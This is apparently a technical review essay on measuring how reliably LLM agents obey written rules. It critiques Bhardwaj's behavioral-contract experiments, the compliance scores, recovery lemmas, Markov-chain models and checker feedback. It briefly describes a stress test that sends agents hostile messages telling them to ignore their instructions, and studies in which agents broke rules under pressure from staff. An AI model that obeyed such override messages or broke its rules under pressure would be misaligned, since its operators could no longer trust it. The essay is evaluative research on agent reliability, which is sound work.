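- The **operational layer** checks whether current conditions are among those for which the robot has been certified. It guarantees that the robot stays within those conditions. If a clinical procedure is under way in Room 15, it blocks that visit.
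- The **functional layer** controls the robot while it moves. It guarantees that there is no collision and that the arm never exceeds its force limit, and it stops the robot if something goes wrong.

Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption, as in the assume-guarantee contracts of the previous decade.

The argument for three layers is that different runs can look identical at the time of a check. If two runs have the same plan but Room 15 is free in one and closed in the other, a check of the plan alone cannot tell them apart. Even if the starting conditions also match, a resident may step into the robot's path in only one run. A check during the movement can catch this, but it comes too late to stop an unauthorised plan from starting. Similarly, the shop agent's software can detect an unapproved $900 refund in a plan before the conversation, but it has to read the order database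 to find that the customer has already been refunded.

Bensalem and colleagues allow that one component could carry out all three checks in turn, but they count it as a three-layer system with hidden boundaries. This makes their claim difficult to refute, because any single component that worked would count as three layers. The argument shows that some checks have to wait for information. It is less convincing as a case for three separately certified layers, whose main benefit is that an auditor can examine each one. The third layer's guarantees also concern physical motion, and it's not obvious what they would be for an agent that only issues refunds.

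The probability that the whole system is safe is the user layer's success rate, times the operational layer's success rate when the user layer has succeeded, times the functional layer's success rate when both have. With illustrative values of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, this comes to 0.857. The formula doesn't require the layers to fail independently. If an operator knows only each layer's overall success rate (0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 in the example), the failure rates add up to 23%, so the system is safe at least 77% of the time.

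Bensalem and colleagues present another formula as a tighter lower bound, but it is an upper bound. It starts from 0.77 and adds back the runs in which two layers fail together, giving 0.830. A run in which all three layers fail is subtracted three times and added back three times, so it is counted as safe. Their exact calculation from the same inputs gives 0.826. Their two exact formulas also disagree (0.826 and 0.857) because the illustrative inputs are inconsistent with each other. In this position paper, they report no experiments and say that an operator must estimate the rates again whenever the underlying model changes.

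### The worst permitted choice

Arya and colleagues remove the language model's sampling from the run. The model writes a list of rules in advance, and ordinary software follows the list, so only the environment remains random. In their main test, an agent on a grid must visit three goals in order while avoiding a moving obstacle. Each move goes in the intended direction 70% of the time and slips to each side 15% of the time.

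A rule can permit several moves, such as any move that brings the agent closer to the next goal and can't slip into the obstacle's path. The list meets a requirement only if the probability of satisfying it reaches the threshold under the worst permitted choice of moves, so a list that passes will meet the threshold however the agent chooses. Suppose a list permits two routes to a goal, one that succeeds 86% of the time and one that succeeds 79%. An agent that tossed a coin between them would succeed 82.5% of the time, but the list would still fail a threshold of 0.8 because it permits an agent that always takes the worse route. Delahaye and Caillaud's contracts handled unknown inputs in the same way.

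The worst case matters less in practice because the software "freezes" each list before deployment, keeping only one preferred move for each situation. The final check covers this frozen version, so the worst permitted choice is also the only one. The broader check is more useful earlier, while the language model is revising its rules in response to failures.

Each requirement also has its own threshold, so meeting every threshold does not ensure that a run is likely to satisfy all the requirements at once. For example, the agent must avoid the obstacle with probability at least 0.7 on the way to each of the three goals. If each requirement fails in a different 30% of runs, the agent meets all three thresholds but completes the whole trip without a collision only 10% of the time.

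PRISM, a program that checks probabilistic models, calculates an upper and a lower bound on each probability, which is stronger evidence than a sample of runs. The software accepts a list only if the less favorable bound meets the threshold. In one example, a list with a worst case of 0.793 misses a threshold of 0.8, and the language model writes a new one that reaches 0.822. Lists written by Claude Haiku 5.5 passed every requirement on about 90% of maps that the language model had not seen, compared with at most 77% for controllers produced by other learning methods. The 90% is a share of maps, not a compliance probability. No list passed on the long games of Pac-Man, where the chance of being caught had to be at most 0.56. For games of length 50, even the best possible strategy beats that limit by only 0.009.

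Checking a stored list took a median of 2.7 seconds, compared with 808 seconds to generate a new one, so the method suits an agent that faces many variants of the same problem. However, the method needs an exact model of the environment. The designers of a grid world can set the chance of a slip to 0.15, but the shop doesn't know how likely each customer reply is.

### Scores without a threshold

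Rhodes and Singer start from a written policy, such as a financial regulation or the behavioral specification that an AI company publishes for its own models. They extract the obligations that a model could meet or break in a single response, and write four prompts for each, ranging from a direct request to adversarial pressure. A second language model judges each response as compliant (0), marginal (0.5) or a violation (1). The score is

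1 − Σ (weight × average violation) / Σ weight

where hard obligations have a weight of 5 and soft ones 1.5. Suppose the shop has two rules, a hard refund limit and a soft rule about tone. An agent that exceeds the limit on one prompt in four and is always polite scores 1 − (5 × 0.25)/6.5, or about 0.81. One that never exceeds the limit but is always rude scores about 0.77. The agent that overspends therefore gets the higher score, whereas under Bhardwaj's definition a single hard violation would breach the contract.

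A separate robustness measure is the drop in score from direct requests to adversarial ones. GPT-4o's score fell by 0.213, while two Claude models scored very slightly higher on adversarial requests. Refusals also need their own measure, because the score excludes prompts the model declines, so a model could avoid violations by refusing everything. Rhodes and Singer have specified such a measure but not yet tested it in full. As a partial check, they counted every refusal as a violation on the OpenAI specification, which lowered the scores of GPT-4o and the Claude models by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

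The choice of judge had a larger effect. One model's score varied by as much as 0.216 across three judges, although the ranking of the models hardly changed. A company could therefore use the score to choose between two models, but whether a model met a required minimum of 0.8 could depend heavily on the judge.

ContractBench needs no judge because a program can check its rules. It tests how agents handle items such as temporary download links, which work only until they expire and only if the agent passes on every character unchanged. Failing either condition for any such item makes the whole run non-compliant, but Wang and colleagues then average over runs. They ran 38 models three times on each of 33 tasks, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 77 of its 99 runs (77.8%). Success rates for successive versions of GPT-5 were 23%, 71%, 49% and 75%, so the rate for one version is a poor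 guide to the next version's rate.

### Two agents with the same average

Suppose the shop receives 20 kinds of request equally often, and every session has ten steps. One agent handles 19 kinds perfectly but breaks a rule at every step when a customer wants a refund on a gift card. Another has a 5% chance of breaking a rule at each step, independently, whatever the request. Both comply at 95% of steps.

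| Measure | Fails on gift cards | Fails at random |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that comply | 95% | 95% |
| Sessions with no violation | 95% | 59.9% |
| Expected share of request types with five clean sessions out of five | 95% | 7.7% |
| Sessions in which no violation lasts more than two steps | 95% | 99.9% |

If the rule is the refund limit, the shop should prefer the first agent, and it can prevent most of the remaining violations by sending gift-card requests to a human. If the rule is about tone and a couple of curt replies do little harm, the second agent is better. A threshold of 97% of sessions with recovery within two steps would pass the second agent and fail the first, while a threshold of 90% of sessions with no violation would do the reverse.

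The third measure in the table requires all of n repeated attempts at the same task to succeed. If the attempts are independent, the qᵀ formula applies, with attempts in place of steps. The result depends on n, so a requirement of this kind has to state both the number of attempts and how often the agent must pass. An agent with a 95% chance of a clean session has only a 36% chance of 20 clean sessions in a row. To have a 90% chance, it would need about 99.5% per session. More attempts make no difference for the agent that fails on gift cards, because it fails on the same requests every time.

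Rhodes and Singer found a gap between the average and the all-of-n figure in practice. On OpenAI's specification, GPT-4o violated hard constraints on 36.2% of prompts, but it broke 70.7% of the constraints at least once. With four independent prompts per constraint, the second figure would have been about 83%, so the violations were somewhat concentrated in particular constraints. (The four prompts apply different amounts of pressure, so they are not true repeats.)

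ContractBench's overall success rate does not determine how many tasks a model completed on all three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 failed 22 of its 99 runs, three on each of 33 tasks. It could have succeeded on all three attempts at as many as 25 tasks, if the failures were concentrated in as few tasks as possible, or as few as 11, if each failure was on a different task.

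## What did the tests of contracted agents measure?

Bhardwaj tested his contracts in 1,980 sessions with seven language models from six companies. He reports that agents under contract mostly obeyed their hard constraints, and that some models always recovered from soft violations. He also describes a "transparency effect", in which contracts reveal violations that would otherwise go unnoticed. But he never reports p, the central probability in his definition, and his tables conflict with several of his conclusions.

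### A benchmark with no agent in it

The preprint also includes a benchmark of 200 scenarios, which tests only the checking software. Each scenario is a prepared transcript of five to eight steps that already contains the facts the checker needs. For example, if a step is labeled "personal data detected: true" and the contract forbids disclosing personal data, the checker should report a violation. The checker found every violation, but Bhardwaj acknowledges that this accuracy is largely by design. Checking a label is easy, and the benchmark does not test whether software can spot personal data in an agent's actual reply.

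He makes a stronger claim about the 50 transcripts that simulate pressure on the agent, such as failed tools or manipulative users. They averaged 0.974 on his reliability index, a composite score from 0 to 1, which he takes as a sign that the system maintains its guarantees under adversarial conditions. But the software was reading finished transcripts, so it could not maintain any guarantees. The index also averaged 0.954 over all 200 scenarios, although 117 of them contained a hard violation, which breaches the contract.

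### One adviser, twelve rules

In the live experiments, the models acted as financial advisers on ten tasks, such as retirement planning and debt consolidation. The contract had 12 rules to check at each turn. The hard constraints included bans on leaking personal data and making unauthorised trades, and the soft ones covered matters like tone, confidence and cost. In the main experiment, each model did every task three times with the contract and three times without it, giving 30 six-turn sessions per model in each condition.

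With a contract, the model's system prompt contained all the rules, and GPT-4o-mini checked each reply against each rule. If a reply broke a soft constraint, the software identified the broken rule and prompted the model to try again, at most once per turn. The software recorded hard violations but did not try to correct them. Without a contract, the model received only a description of its role, and the same evaluator scored the transcript afterwards.

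| Model | Hard compliance, contract | Hard compliance, no contract | Soft violations per session, contract | Soft violations per session, no contract | Reliability index, contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 6.07 | 0.00 | 0.949 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.946 | 0.914 | 6.50 | 0.30 | 0.930 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.995 | 0.993 | 6.10 | 0.03 | 0.948 |
| Grok-4 Fast | 0.989 | 0.986 | 6.77 | 0.17 | 0.940 |
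| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.000 | 0.997 | 5.23 | 0.00 | 0.956 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.882 | 0.838 | 6.83 | 0.20 | 0.908 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.000 | 1.000 | 5.57 | 0.00 | 0.954 |

Hard compliance is the average share of hard constraints that the agent met at each turn. The contract raised it significantly for two models, Mistral Large 3 and Claude Opus 4.6, and Bhardwaj credits runtime enforcement. But the software only recorded hard violations, so the improvement more likely came from putting the rules in the prompt, perhaps helped indirectly by the corrections of soft violations. Additional sessions with the rules in the prompt but no monitor would have separated the effect of the prompt from that of enforcement.

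### The missing p

The threshold p applies to the probability that a session has no hard violation and to the probability that every soft violation in it ends within k steps. Bhardwaj estimates neither probability and reports only average compliance and average numbers of violations.

For three models, the hard half of the definition is easy to work out. GPT-5.2, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini had hard compliance of 1.000 under contract, so all 30 of their sessions were clean. (Thirty sessions are too few to rule out a true rate of about 91%.)

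Mistral Large 3 averaged 4.23 hard violations per contracted session, and at most two of its 30 sessions can have been clean. The average alone would be consistent with as many as 26 clean sessions, if the model broke nearly every hard constraint at nearly every turn of the other four. The tighter limit comes from the preprint's effect size, which is the difference between the two conditions divided by their pooled standard deviation. For Mistral's hard compliance, the difference was 4.5 percentage points and the effect size was 1.69, so the pooled standard deviation was about 2.7 points. Even if all of that variation came from the contracted sessions, their standard deviation would be only 3.8 points. A clean session scores 100%, which is 11.8 points above Mistral's average, so more than two clean sessions would produce too much variation. The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 gives at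 most 11 clean sessions.

Mistral's estimated chance of a session without a hard violation is therefore at most 7%, while its reliability index is 0.908. The difference matters because Bhardwaj uses the index as if it were p. His chart of how many sessions it takes to certify an agent plots each model by its index score on an axis labelled as the true compliance probability.

The index is a weighted sum:

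Θ = α₁ × compliance + α₂ × (1 − drift) + α₃ × 1/(1 + E) + α₄ × S

Drift is supposed to combine the share of rules broken with a measure of how far the agent's actions depart from a reference pattern. E is the average number of steps to recover, divided by the severity of the violation, and S compares compliance under stress with compliance in normal conditions. The preprint does not give the weights, but its sequel, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), gives defaults of 0.35, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20.

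With these weights, a much simpler formula reproduces all seven scores in the table:

Θ = 0.4 + 0.6 × average compliance

Mistral's average over hard and soft constraints was 0.846, for instance, and 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.846 is 0.908. The formula works because each model's drift score equals the share of rules it broke, and because every model seems to have received full marks for E and S. An agent that broke every rule at every turn would then still score 0.4. Full marks for S make sense because the main experiment had no stress test. Full marks for E would make sense if every correction happened within the same turn, because E would then be zero. But the sequel defines E as the number of violation events. If each of Mistral's 11 or so violations per session counted as an event, its index would fall to about 0.72.

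*AgentAssay* (2026), another paper on agent testing, makes the meaning of p less clear. It describes (p, δ, k)-satisfaction as a success rate above p over k consecutive observations, with drift below δ. This version has no recovery deadline and uses k for the number of observations instead.

### Violations that the replay did not find

The tests recorded 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session for agents with the contract and at most 0.3 for agents without it. Bhardwaj argues that the contract only made existing violations visible, as a new test suite reveals bugs that were already in a program. He calls this transparency effect the central finding of the work.

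Bhardwaj's evaluator applied the same rules to the transcripts of the uncontracted sessions. If those agents had been committing about six violations per session unnoticed, it should have found them. Yet he says that the near-perfect uncontracted scores "reflect the absence of monitoring, not the absence of violations". If he is right, the scores don't measure behavior and can't be meaningfully compared with the contracted scores. If the evaluator did check the transcripts properly, the agents followed the soft constraints better when they hadn't been told what the constraints were.

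GPT-5.2 averaged 6.07 soft violations per session under contract and none without, with an effect size of 33.82. The only whole-number counts that fit both the average and the effect size are six violations in each of 28 sessions and seven in each of the other two. A language model's behavior is rarely so regular. Six violations in six turns suggests that one soft constraint failed at every turn. In a separate experiment with 12-turn sessions, GPT-5.2's drift score stayed near 0.083, which is one broken rule out of 12, for the first eight turns.

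The same rule failed every time under contract and never without one. The contract itself may have caused these violations, because reading the rules could have changed the replies. For example, a model that has just read a list of compliance requirements might add so many disclaimers that the judge marks down its tone.

A fault in the checking is at least as plausible. Bhardwaj lists as a limitation that his software relies on another program to supply certain values, such as a confidence score. If the live monitor counted a missing value as a violation and the replay ignored it, there would be one violation per turn with a contract and none without.

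The soft compliance scores and violation counts for uncontracted agents are also inconsistent. Under contract, the figures for all seven models fit a contract with six soft constraints, which makes 36 soft checks in a six-turn session. Without a contract, Grok-4 Fast had a soft compliance score of 0.939, which implies about 2.2 failed checks per session, but the table lists 0.17 violations. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.987, which also implies some violations, but the table lists none. Even the counts implied by the scores are well below the contracted counts, so this inconsistency doesn't explain the whole gap. But it suggests that the evaluator counted violations differently in the two conditions.

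Content filters may also have contributed. Microsoft Azure's default filter blocked 40–60% of multi-turn sessions when the contract's rules were in the prompt, apparently because of words such as "prohibited". Bhardwaj switched to a less restrictive filter and softened the wording. When the filter still blocked a reply, his software recorded it as empty, and he does not say how many empty replies remained. Random blocking is unlikely to have produced GPT-5.2's regular pattern, but it could have affected other models.

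A blind test could decide between these explanations. People could score sessions with and without a contract, not knowing which were which. If they found six violations in every session, the transparency effect would be real.

The same pattern makes it impossible to say whether the agents met the soft half of the definition. An agent that breaks one of six soft constraints has a soft compliance score of 0.833. Bhardwaj suggests that a company might choose δ = 0.10 and k = 3, which would require a score of at least 0.9, with recovery within three steps. If GPT-5.2 broke one soft constraint at every turn, it would fail every session under those settings. With δ = 0.20, a score of 0.833 would be acceptable, and GPT-5.2 would pass almost every time. The preprint leaves the contract's values of p, δ and k as placeholders, so the estimated p could be close to zero or close to one.

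### Longer sessions and hostile messages

Another experiment doubled the sessions to 12 turns for four of the models.

| Model | Soft violations, contract | Soft violations, no contract | Successful recoveries | Highest drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.70 | 0.03 | 100% | 0.169 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.63 | 0.67 | 100% | 0.253 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.80 | 0.00 | 50% | 0.144 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 19.27 | 0.57 | 17% | 0.264 |

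GPT-5.2 recovered from every violation but still committed more than one per turn. This can happen if the model corrects its reply when asked and then breaks the same rule in the next one. The preprint is inconsistent about which reply it scores. In its description of the experiments, the corrected reply is the official one, but in its description of the software, the scores reflect the reply before correction. Only scoring the reply before correction is consistent with a model that always recovers yet has violations at every turn.

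Bhardwaj had predicted that drift would level off under contract and keep growing without one. He did not calculate drift for the uncontracted sessions, so the experiment could not compare the two. Under contract, drift was fairly stable at first and then rose in the second half of the session for all four models. He emphasises that drift never reached the contract's alert threshold, but 12 turns are not enough to show that it had stopped rising.

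The stress test inserted a hostile message at the third turn. The message told the model to ignore its instructions, gave it contradictory advice, or pushed at the limits of the rules. Testing four models with these three kinds of message gave 12 combinations. Hard compliance after the message ranged from 0.911 to 1.000. It was perfect in six combinations (the paper's text gives seven) and fell in only two: Llama 3.3 70B dropped from 1.000 to 0.933 after contradictory advice, and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from 0.980 to 0.943 after a message that pushed at the limits of the rules.

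These results are encouraging for the models, but they do not show that the contract protected them, because the table has no hard-compliance figures for uncontracted agents under attack. Four of the 12 combinations also ended below 0.95, the level Bhardwaj had predicted contracted agents would stay above.

Direct attempts to override the instructions reduced soft violations in all four models, and Mistral's hard compliance rose from 0.906 to 1.000. Bhardwaj thinks most of the models recognised the attack and became more cautious. A simpler explanation is that a model that refuses such a message gives no financial advice, so it has fewer chances to break rules about it.

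GPT-5.2's recovery rate under stress was zero. He says this is because it had no hard violations to recover from. But he also says the software tries to correct only soft violations, and GPT-5.2's soft violations increased after two of the three kinds of message.

### Removing parts of the contract

Bhardwaj ran an ablation study, in which parts of a system are removed to find out what each one contributes. He compared five versions of the contract on four models, in what he describes as 600 independent six-turn sessions. The results for Llama 3.3 70B are typical.

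| Version | Hard compliance | Soft compliance | Soft violations | Drift | Recovery | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full contract | 0.999 | 0.890 | 3.97 | 0.056 | 100% | 0.967 |
| Hard constraints only | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.00 | 0.056 | 100% | 0.983 |
| Soft constraints only | 1.000 | 0.890 | 3.97 | 0.056 | 3% | 0.768 |
| Drift tracking only | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.00 | 0.056 | 100% | 0.983 |
| No recovery | 0.999 | 0.890 | 3.97 | 0.056 | 3% | 0.768 |

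The index goes up when the soft constraints are removed, because an agent with no soft constraints cannot break any and gets the maximum score for soft compliance. Bhardwaj points this out and warns that the higher score does not mean better behavior. The same reasoning applies to any comparison between contracts, since a company could raise its agent's index by deleting rules.

He concludes that recovery makes the largest contribution, since removing it lowers the index by about 0.21 on average. Removing it changed only the recovery rate and the index, not compliance or the number of violations. The drop is close to 0.20, the weight of a single term in the formula, which suggests that the term fell to zero when recovery was off. The preprint's ablation section lists recovery success as a component of the index, but the formula uses stress resilience instead. In the sequel, Bhardwaj and colleagues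 say that descriptions equating the two are wrong.

The repeated numbers are harder to explain. With sampled replies, separate sets of 30 sessions should give slightly different averages. Llama's averages did differ between experiments, with the full contract giving 5.23 soft violations per session in the main experiment and 3.97 in this one, for the same tasks and number of turns. But within this experiment, all three versions of the contract with soft constraints gave exactly 3.97, and the other three models show similar repetition. Drift is 0.056 even in the version with no rules to break. Bhardwaj attributes this to drift depending on the pattern of the agent's actions, but in every version with all the rules, drift equals the share of rules broken.

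The token counts are also odd. The study used 3.11 million tokens, or about 5,200 per session, compared with about 24,500 in the main experiment. If the study had run only the full contract, with 30 sessions for each of four models, the average would have been about 25,900, close to the main experiment's figure.

All of this would make sense if the software had run the full contract once and calculated the results for the other versions from the same transcripts. Bhardwaj explicitly says it did not, and the tables alone aren't enough to tell. Different prompts or a different way of counting tokens might explain some of the gap. But until someone can examine the session records, the ablation is weak evidence about how each part of a contract affects an agent's behavior.

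### Checking the judge

Nearly all of these figures depend on verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, which was also one of the seven models tested and gave its own replies a perfect score for hard compliance. Bhardwaj planned to check it against a human expert in financial regulation and a second AI judge, Claude Haiku, on 100 sessions with 7,200 separate verdicts. He aimed for a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.75. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. He writes that the discussion section reports the agreement rates and the judge's errors, but the preprint contains no such results.

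He acknowledges other limits. The live experiments covered only financial advice, used one prompt template per task, and ran each model at its default temperature. A contract with few or shallow rules can produce high scores and a false sense of security. The software does not correct violations by default, so a company that installs it has to write its own recovery procedures.

No independent replication appears to have been published as of October 2026. The sequel replaces the AI judge with fixed scoring rules, but its main experiment tests whether agents that work together also fail together. Independent testing has become easier. Bhardwaj and colleagues withheld much of the implementation from the preprint because of a patent claim, which they say they have since withdrawn. AgentAssert, the software library that enforces the contracts, is also now available to download.

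## Does recovery make long sessions reliable?

If an agent has a small chance of breaking a rule at each step, its chance of completing a session without a violation falls exponentially with the session's length. Bhardwaj argues that recovery turns this exponential decay into linear decay, which is much slower. He supports this with a lemma about recovery and a theorem about drift. The lemma gives a valid lower bound, but under its own assumptions the true decay is still exponential. The theorem describes an average and does not lead to a value of p.

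### The recovery lemma

Let q be the chance that the agent obeys every relevant rule at a given step, and let r be the chance that it recovers from a violation within the allowed window. A step causes a lasting failure only if the agent breaks a rule and then does not recover, which has probability (1 − q)(1 − r). The chance of at least one such failure in T steps cannot exceed the sum of the chances for the individual steps. (Mathematicians call this the union bound.) Therefore:

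P(the agent recovers from every violation) ≥ 1 − T(1 − q)(1 − r)

In Bhardwaj's example, q is 0.99, r is 0.95 and T is 100. Each step has a 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 chance of a lasting failure, so the chance of at least one over 100 steps is at most 0.05. The agent therefore recovers from every violation in at least 95% of sessions, although only 37% of sessions have no violations.

The straight line is a property of the bound, though, and not of the agent. The lemma assumes that steps are independent, and in that case the exact probability is

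(1 − (1 − q)(1 − r))ᵀ

This is the qᵀ formula again with a lower failure rate.

| Steps (T) | No violation | Recovery from every violation, exact | Recovery from every violation, lemma's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.951 | 0.95 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.779 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.606 | 0.50 |
| 2,000 | 0.000000002 | 0.368 | 0 |

With recovery, the agent is about as reliable at 2,000 steps as it was at 100 steps without recovery. Recovery allows sessions to be 20 times longer at the same reliability because it leaves only one violation in 20 uncorrected. Reliability still follows the same kind of decay as before, and the improvement depends on the recovery rate, r. At 17%, the lowest rate in the 12-turn tests, sessions could be only 1.2 times longer.

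Unlike the exact formula, the union bound does not require independent steps. If the shop knows the chance of a lasting failure at each step, the bound holds however the failures cluster.

The 37% and 95% figures use different standards, because recovery does not prevent violations. In the sequel, Bhardwaj and colleagues stress that the soft condition guarantees recovery but does not limit how far compliance may fall in the meantime. Recovery also does not help with hard constraints such as the refund limit, even if the agent apologises and reverses the payment every time.

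### When violations persist

The lemma assumes that steps are independent, so an agent with a 99% chance of complying at each step also has a 99% chance of complying right after a violation. It would need no recovery mechanism, and r would be at least 0.99 for a window of one step or more. The example sets r to 0.95, which is inconsistent with independent steps. Recovery mechanisms matter only when violations tend to persist, so a useful model has to allow for persistence.

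A Markov chain with two states is enough. At each step the agent is either complying or in violation. If it is complying, it has a chance a of being in violation at the next step. If it is in violation, it has a chance g of returning to compliance. In the long run, violations must end as often as they begin, so the share of steps in compliance times a equals the share in violation times g. This gives:

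long-run compliance = g / (a + g)

The agent misses a recovery window of k steps if it fails to return k times in a row, which has probability (1 − g)ᵏ.

Suppose the shop's agent has a = 0.05 and g = 0.5 for its rule about tone, and the contract sets k = 3. The agent complies at 0.5/0.55, or about 91%, of steps, and its violations last two steps on average. A session of 100 steps contains about 4.5 violation episodes. Each has a 0.5³ = 12.5% chance of outlasting the window, so a session averages about 0.57 missed deadlines. The chance of a session with none is roughly e^(−0.57), or 57%. Under Bhardwaj's definition, a session also fails if it ends before the agent has recovered, which lowers the figure to about 52%.

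The average rate of compliance reveals little about how many sessions meet the deadline. These three agents all comply at 91% of steps:

| Chance of entering violation (a) | Chance of leaving it (g) | Average length of a violation | 100-step sessions with no missed deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.091 | 0.909 | 1.1 steps | 99.4% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 2 steps | 57% |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 5 steps | 38% |

The agent in the top row has independent steps. The agent in the bottom row starts the fewest violations but takes the longest to end them.

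Even with recovery, the probability p that an agent meets every deadline falls exponentially as sessions get longer. Over 1,000 steps, the agent in the middle row meets every deadline in only about 0.3% of sessions, although recovery keeps its average compliance steady at 91% of steps.

If the shop wanted 95% of 100-step sessions to have no missed deadline, it could improve the agent until g was about 0.78, or leave the agent alone and extend the window from three steps to seven. When g is 0.5, each extra step halves the chance of missing the deadline, so even a session ten times longer needs a window only three or four steps longer. A company can therefore reach almost any p by choosing a large enough k, but with a seven-step window its customers could get as many as seven rude replies in a row.

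### Do models recover without help?

The chain treats a and g as constants, but experiments suggest that both change during a session.

A model that sees its own past errors in the conversation can go on to make more of them, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls self-conditioning. In the chain, *a* would then rise after each violation. Asking the model to verify its own work did not fully solve the problem. Showing it only the most recent turns helped considerably, because it no longer saw its old errors, but this works only for tasks that don't depend on earlier turns. The shop's agent, for example, might forget that a supervisor had already refused to approve a refund.

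Self-conditioning may matter less for newer models. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes in its review of this research that the effect did not depend on model size but disappeared when the model reasoned at length before answering. Its own experiments examine another source of lasting errors. Models had to write down a counter and read it back at every step, and inserting blocks of text into the context disrupted the counter far more than it disrupted the work within each step. If an agent keeps a running total of refunds this way, one slip would make every later total wrong.

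The best-known evidence that models fail to recover comes from Laban and Hayashi's *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025). They compared simulated conversations in which the user's instructions were incomplete at first with ones in which the user gave complete instructions all at once. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions were incomplete at first. They conclude that when models take a wrong turn, they "get lost and do not recover".

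Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute the explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They attribute the drop to a gap between what users mean and what models understand, and report that a method aimed at this gap reduced the drop significantly. If they are right, the low recovery rate is partly due to the conversations, and g could be much higher when the user's intention is clear.

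Recovery also seems to depend on whether anything alerts the model to its mistake. *ASIWorld* (2026) tested agents in a survival game. Every agent that ran short of food eventually found and ate some, and every agent that tried to build on an invalid site eventually found a valid one. In these cases the game made the problem obvious. The agents did much worse when no error message prompted them, such as when they had to remember a detail from instructions read much earlier. Successful recoveries often took extensive trial and error, so many might have missed a short deadline.

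*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites earlier findings that fit this pattern: models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback but can often fix an error when given its location. But breaking a policy may not produce an error message. In the airline test from *Reason Less, Verify More*, no tool returned an error when the agent violated the rules.

The cause of a violation matters too. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) measured how often agents returned to compliance after a neutral prompt. One model, Kimi, did so 62% of the time when it had broken the rule without being pressured, but only 20% of the time when the violation had followed pressure from an employee to cut costs. Resistance also persisted. When DeepSeek had complied without being under pressure, it withstood a later order from a manager 25% of the time. When it had already resisted verbal pressure from a manager,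 it withstood the order 95% of the time. (Some of this difference may come from selection, since the runs that survived the earlier pressure may have been the more robust ones.)

A single average recovery rate can therefore overstate how often an agent recovers in time. Suppose that half of an agent's violations have a 62% chance of ending at each step and the other half have a 20% chance. About 28% of violations will then outlast a three-step window. Applying the average rate of 41% to all of them gives only 21%, because most of the violations that outlast the window come from the 20% group.

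### When does feedback from a checker help?

If models recover better when something points out their mistakes, software could do this. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote et al., 2026) describes such a system. A language model translates a written policy into small programs, which check the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it works. When a program finds a violation, the system sends the agent a description of the problem and lets it continue from there. After five unsuccessful corrections, the system stops and returns no answer.

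They analyse the system with the same two-state chain. A checker changes both of the chain's rates. The new chance of leaving a violation is

g′ = (share of violations caught × chance that feedback fixes them) + (share missed × g)

False alarms affect the chance of entering one:

a′ = (share of compliant steps without a false alarm × a) + (share with one × chance that the agent then goes wrong)

Bhat and colleagues prove that feedback maintains or raises long-run compliance if and only if g′/a′ is at least g/a. This means the benefit of ending violations sooner must at least match the harm from interrupting a compliant agent.

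For example, suppose a checker catches 80% of the shop agent's violations and its feedback fixes 90% of those. Then g′ is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Suppose also that a false alarm has a 20% chance of pushing the agent into a violation. The table shows the effect for sessions of 100 steps and a three-step window.

| Checker | Steps in compliance | Violations started per session | Sessions with no missed deadline |
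|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 4.5 | 57% |
| False alarms on 10% of compliant steps | 92.7% | 6.0 | 97% |
| False alarms on 30% of compliant steps | 89.6% | 8.5 | 95% |

The checker with many false alarms lowers average compliance, so it fails the test in the theorem. But it greatly increases the share of sessions that meet every deadline, because the extra violations are short. It therefore suits a shop that has promised quick recovery, but not one that wants as few rude replies as possible.

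Bhat and colleagues also give conditions under which feedback never lowers the chance of compliance at any step in a run of any length. Feedback must fix violations at least as often as the agent would on its own, and a compliant agent must be at least as likely to stay compliant as a non-compliant one is to recover. False alarms, if there are any, must be no more likely to cause a violation than an ordinary step. The guarantee applies to each step separately, so it does not establish a value of p for whole sessions.

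The model's rates were estimated for two rules on 114 telephone-support tasks. Without the checker, a compliant agent had a 45% chance of entering violation at each step (a = 0.45) and never recovered by itself (g = 0). With the checker, the checks made no mistakes, the feedback always worked, and compliance with the two rules rose from 62% to 100%.

That result is better than the chain alone would suggest. With a = 0.45 and certain recovery at the next step, long-run compliance is 1/1.45, or 69%. Bhat and colleagues point out that long-run values need not match results from short tasks, and they call the exercise an illustration on two rules. Another likely reason for the difference is that the system checks any tool call that would change data before the call takes effect. An attempted violation blocked in time does no harm, so at least some of the improvement probably came from prevention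 rather than recovery, and only prevention helps with the shop's refund limit.

A checker can catch only the violations it has rules for. On the telephone-support tasks, checks based on the written policy alone raised a Qwen3 model's average score from 32% to 42%. Adding rules learned from a few recorded runs raised it to 71%, partly because the policy was incomplete. For instance, the policy allowed a data top-up of "at most" 2 GB, but the tasks required exactly 2 GB. Checks for the tool calls each task needed brought the score to 88%.

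Another of their experiments, on finding paths through mazes, suggests that the chance of recovery falls with each failed correction. Of 281 runs that needed at least one correction, 78 needed a second, 45 a third, 32 a fourth and 24 a fifth. The share of runs needing another correction rose from 28% after the first to 75% after the fourth. If it had stayed at 28%, fewer than two runs would have reached a fifth. Some of the later corrections may have addressed new errors, but repeated corrections were still concentrated in a small group of runs. A chain with a constant g would underestimate how often such runs miss a deadline.

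### What the drift theorem leaves out

Bhardwaj's other argument concerns drift, his measure of how far an agent's behavior has moved from what the contract requires. He models it with an equation from physics, the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process:

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

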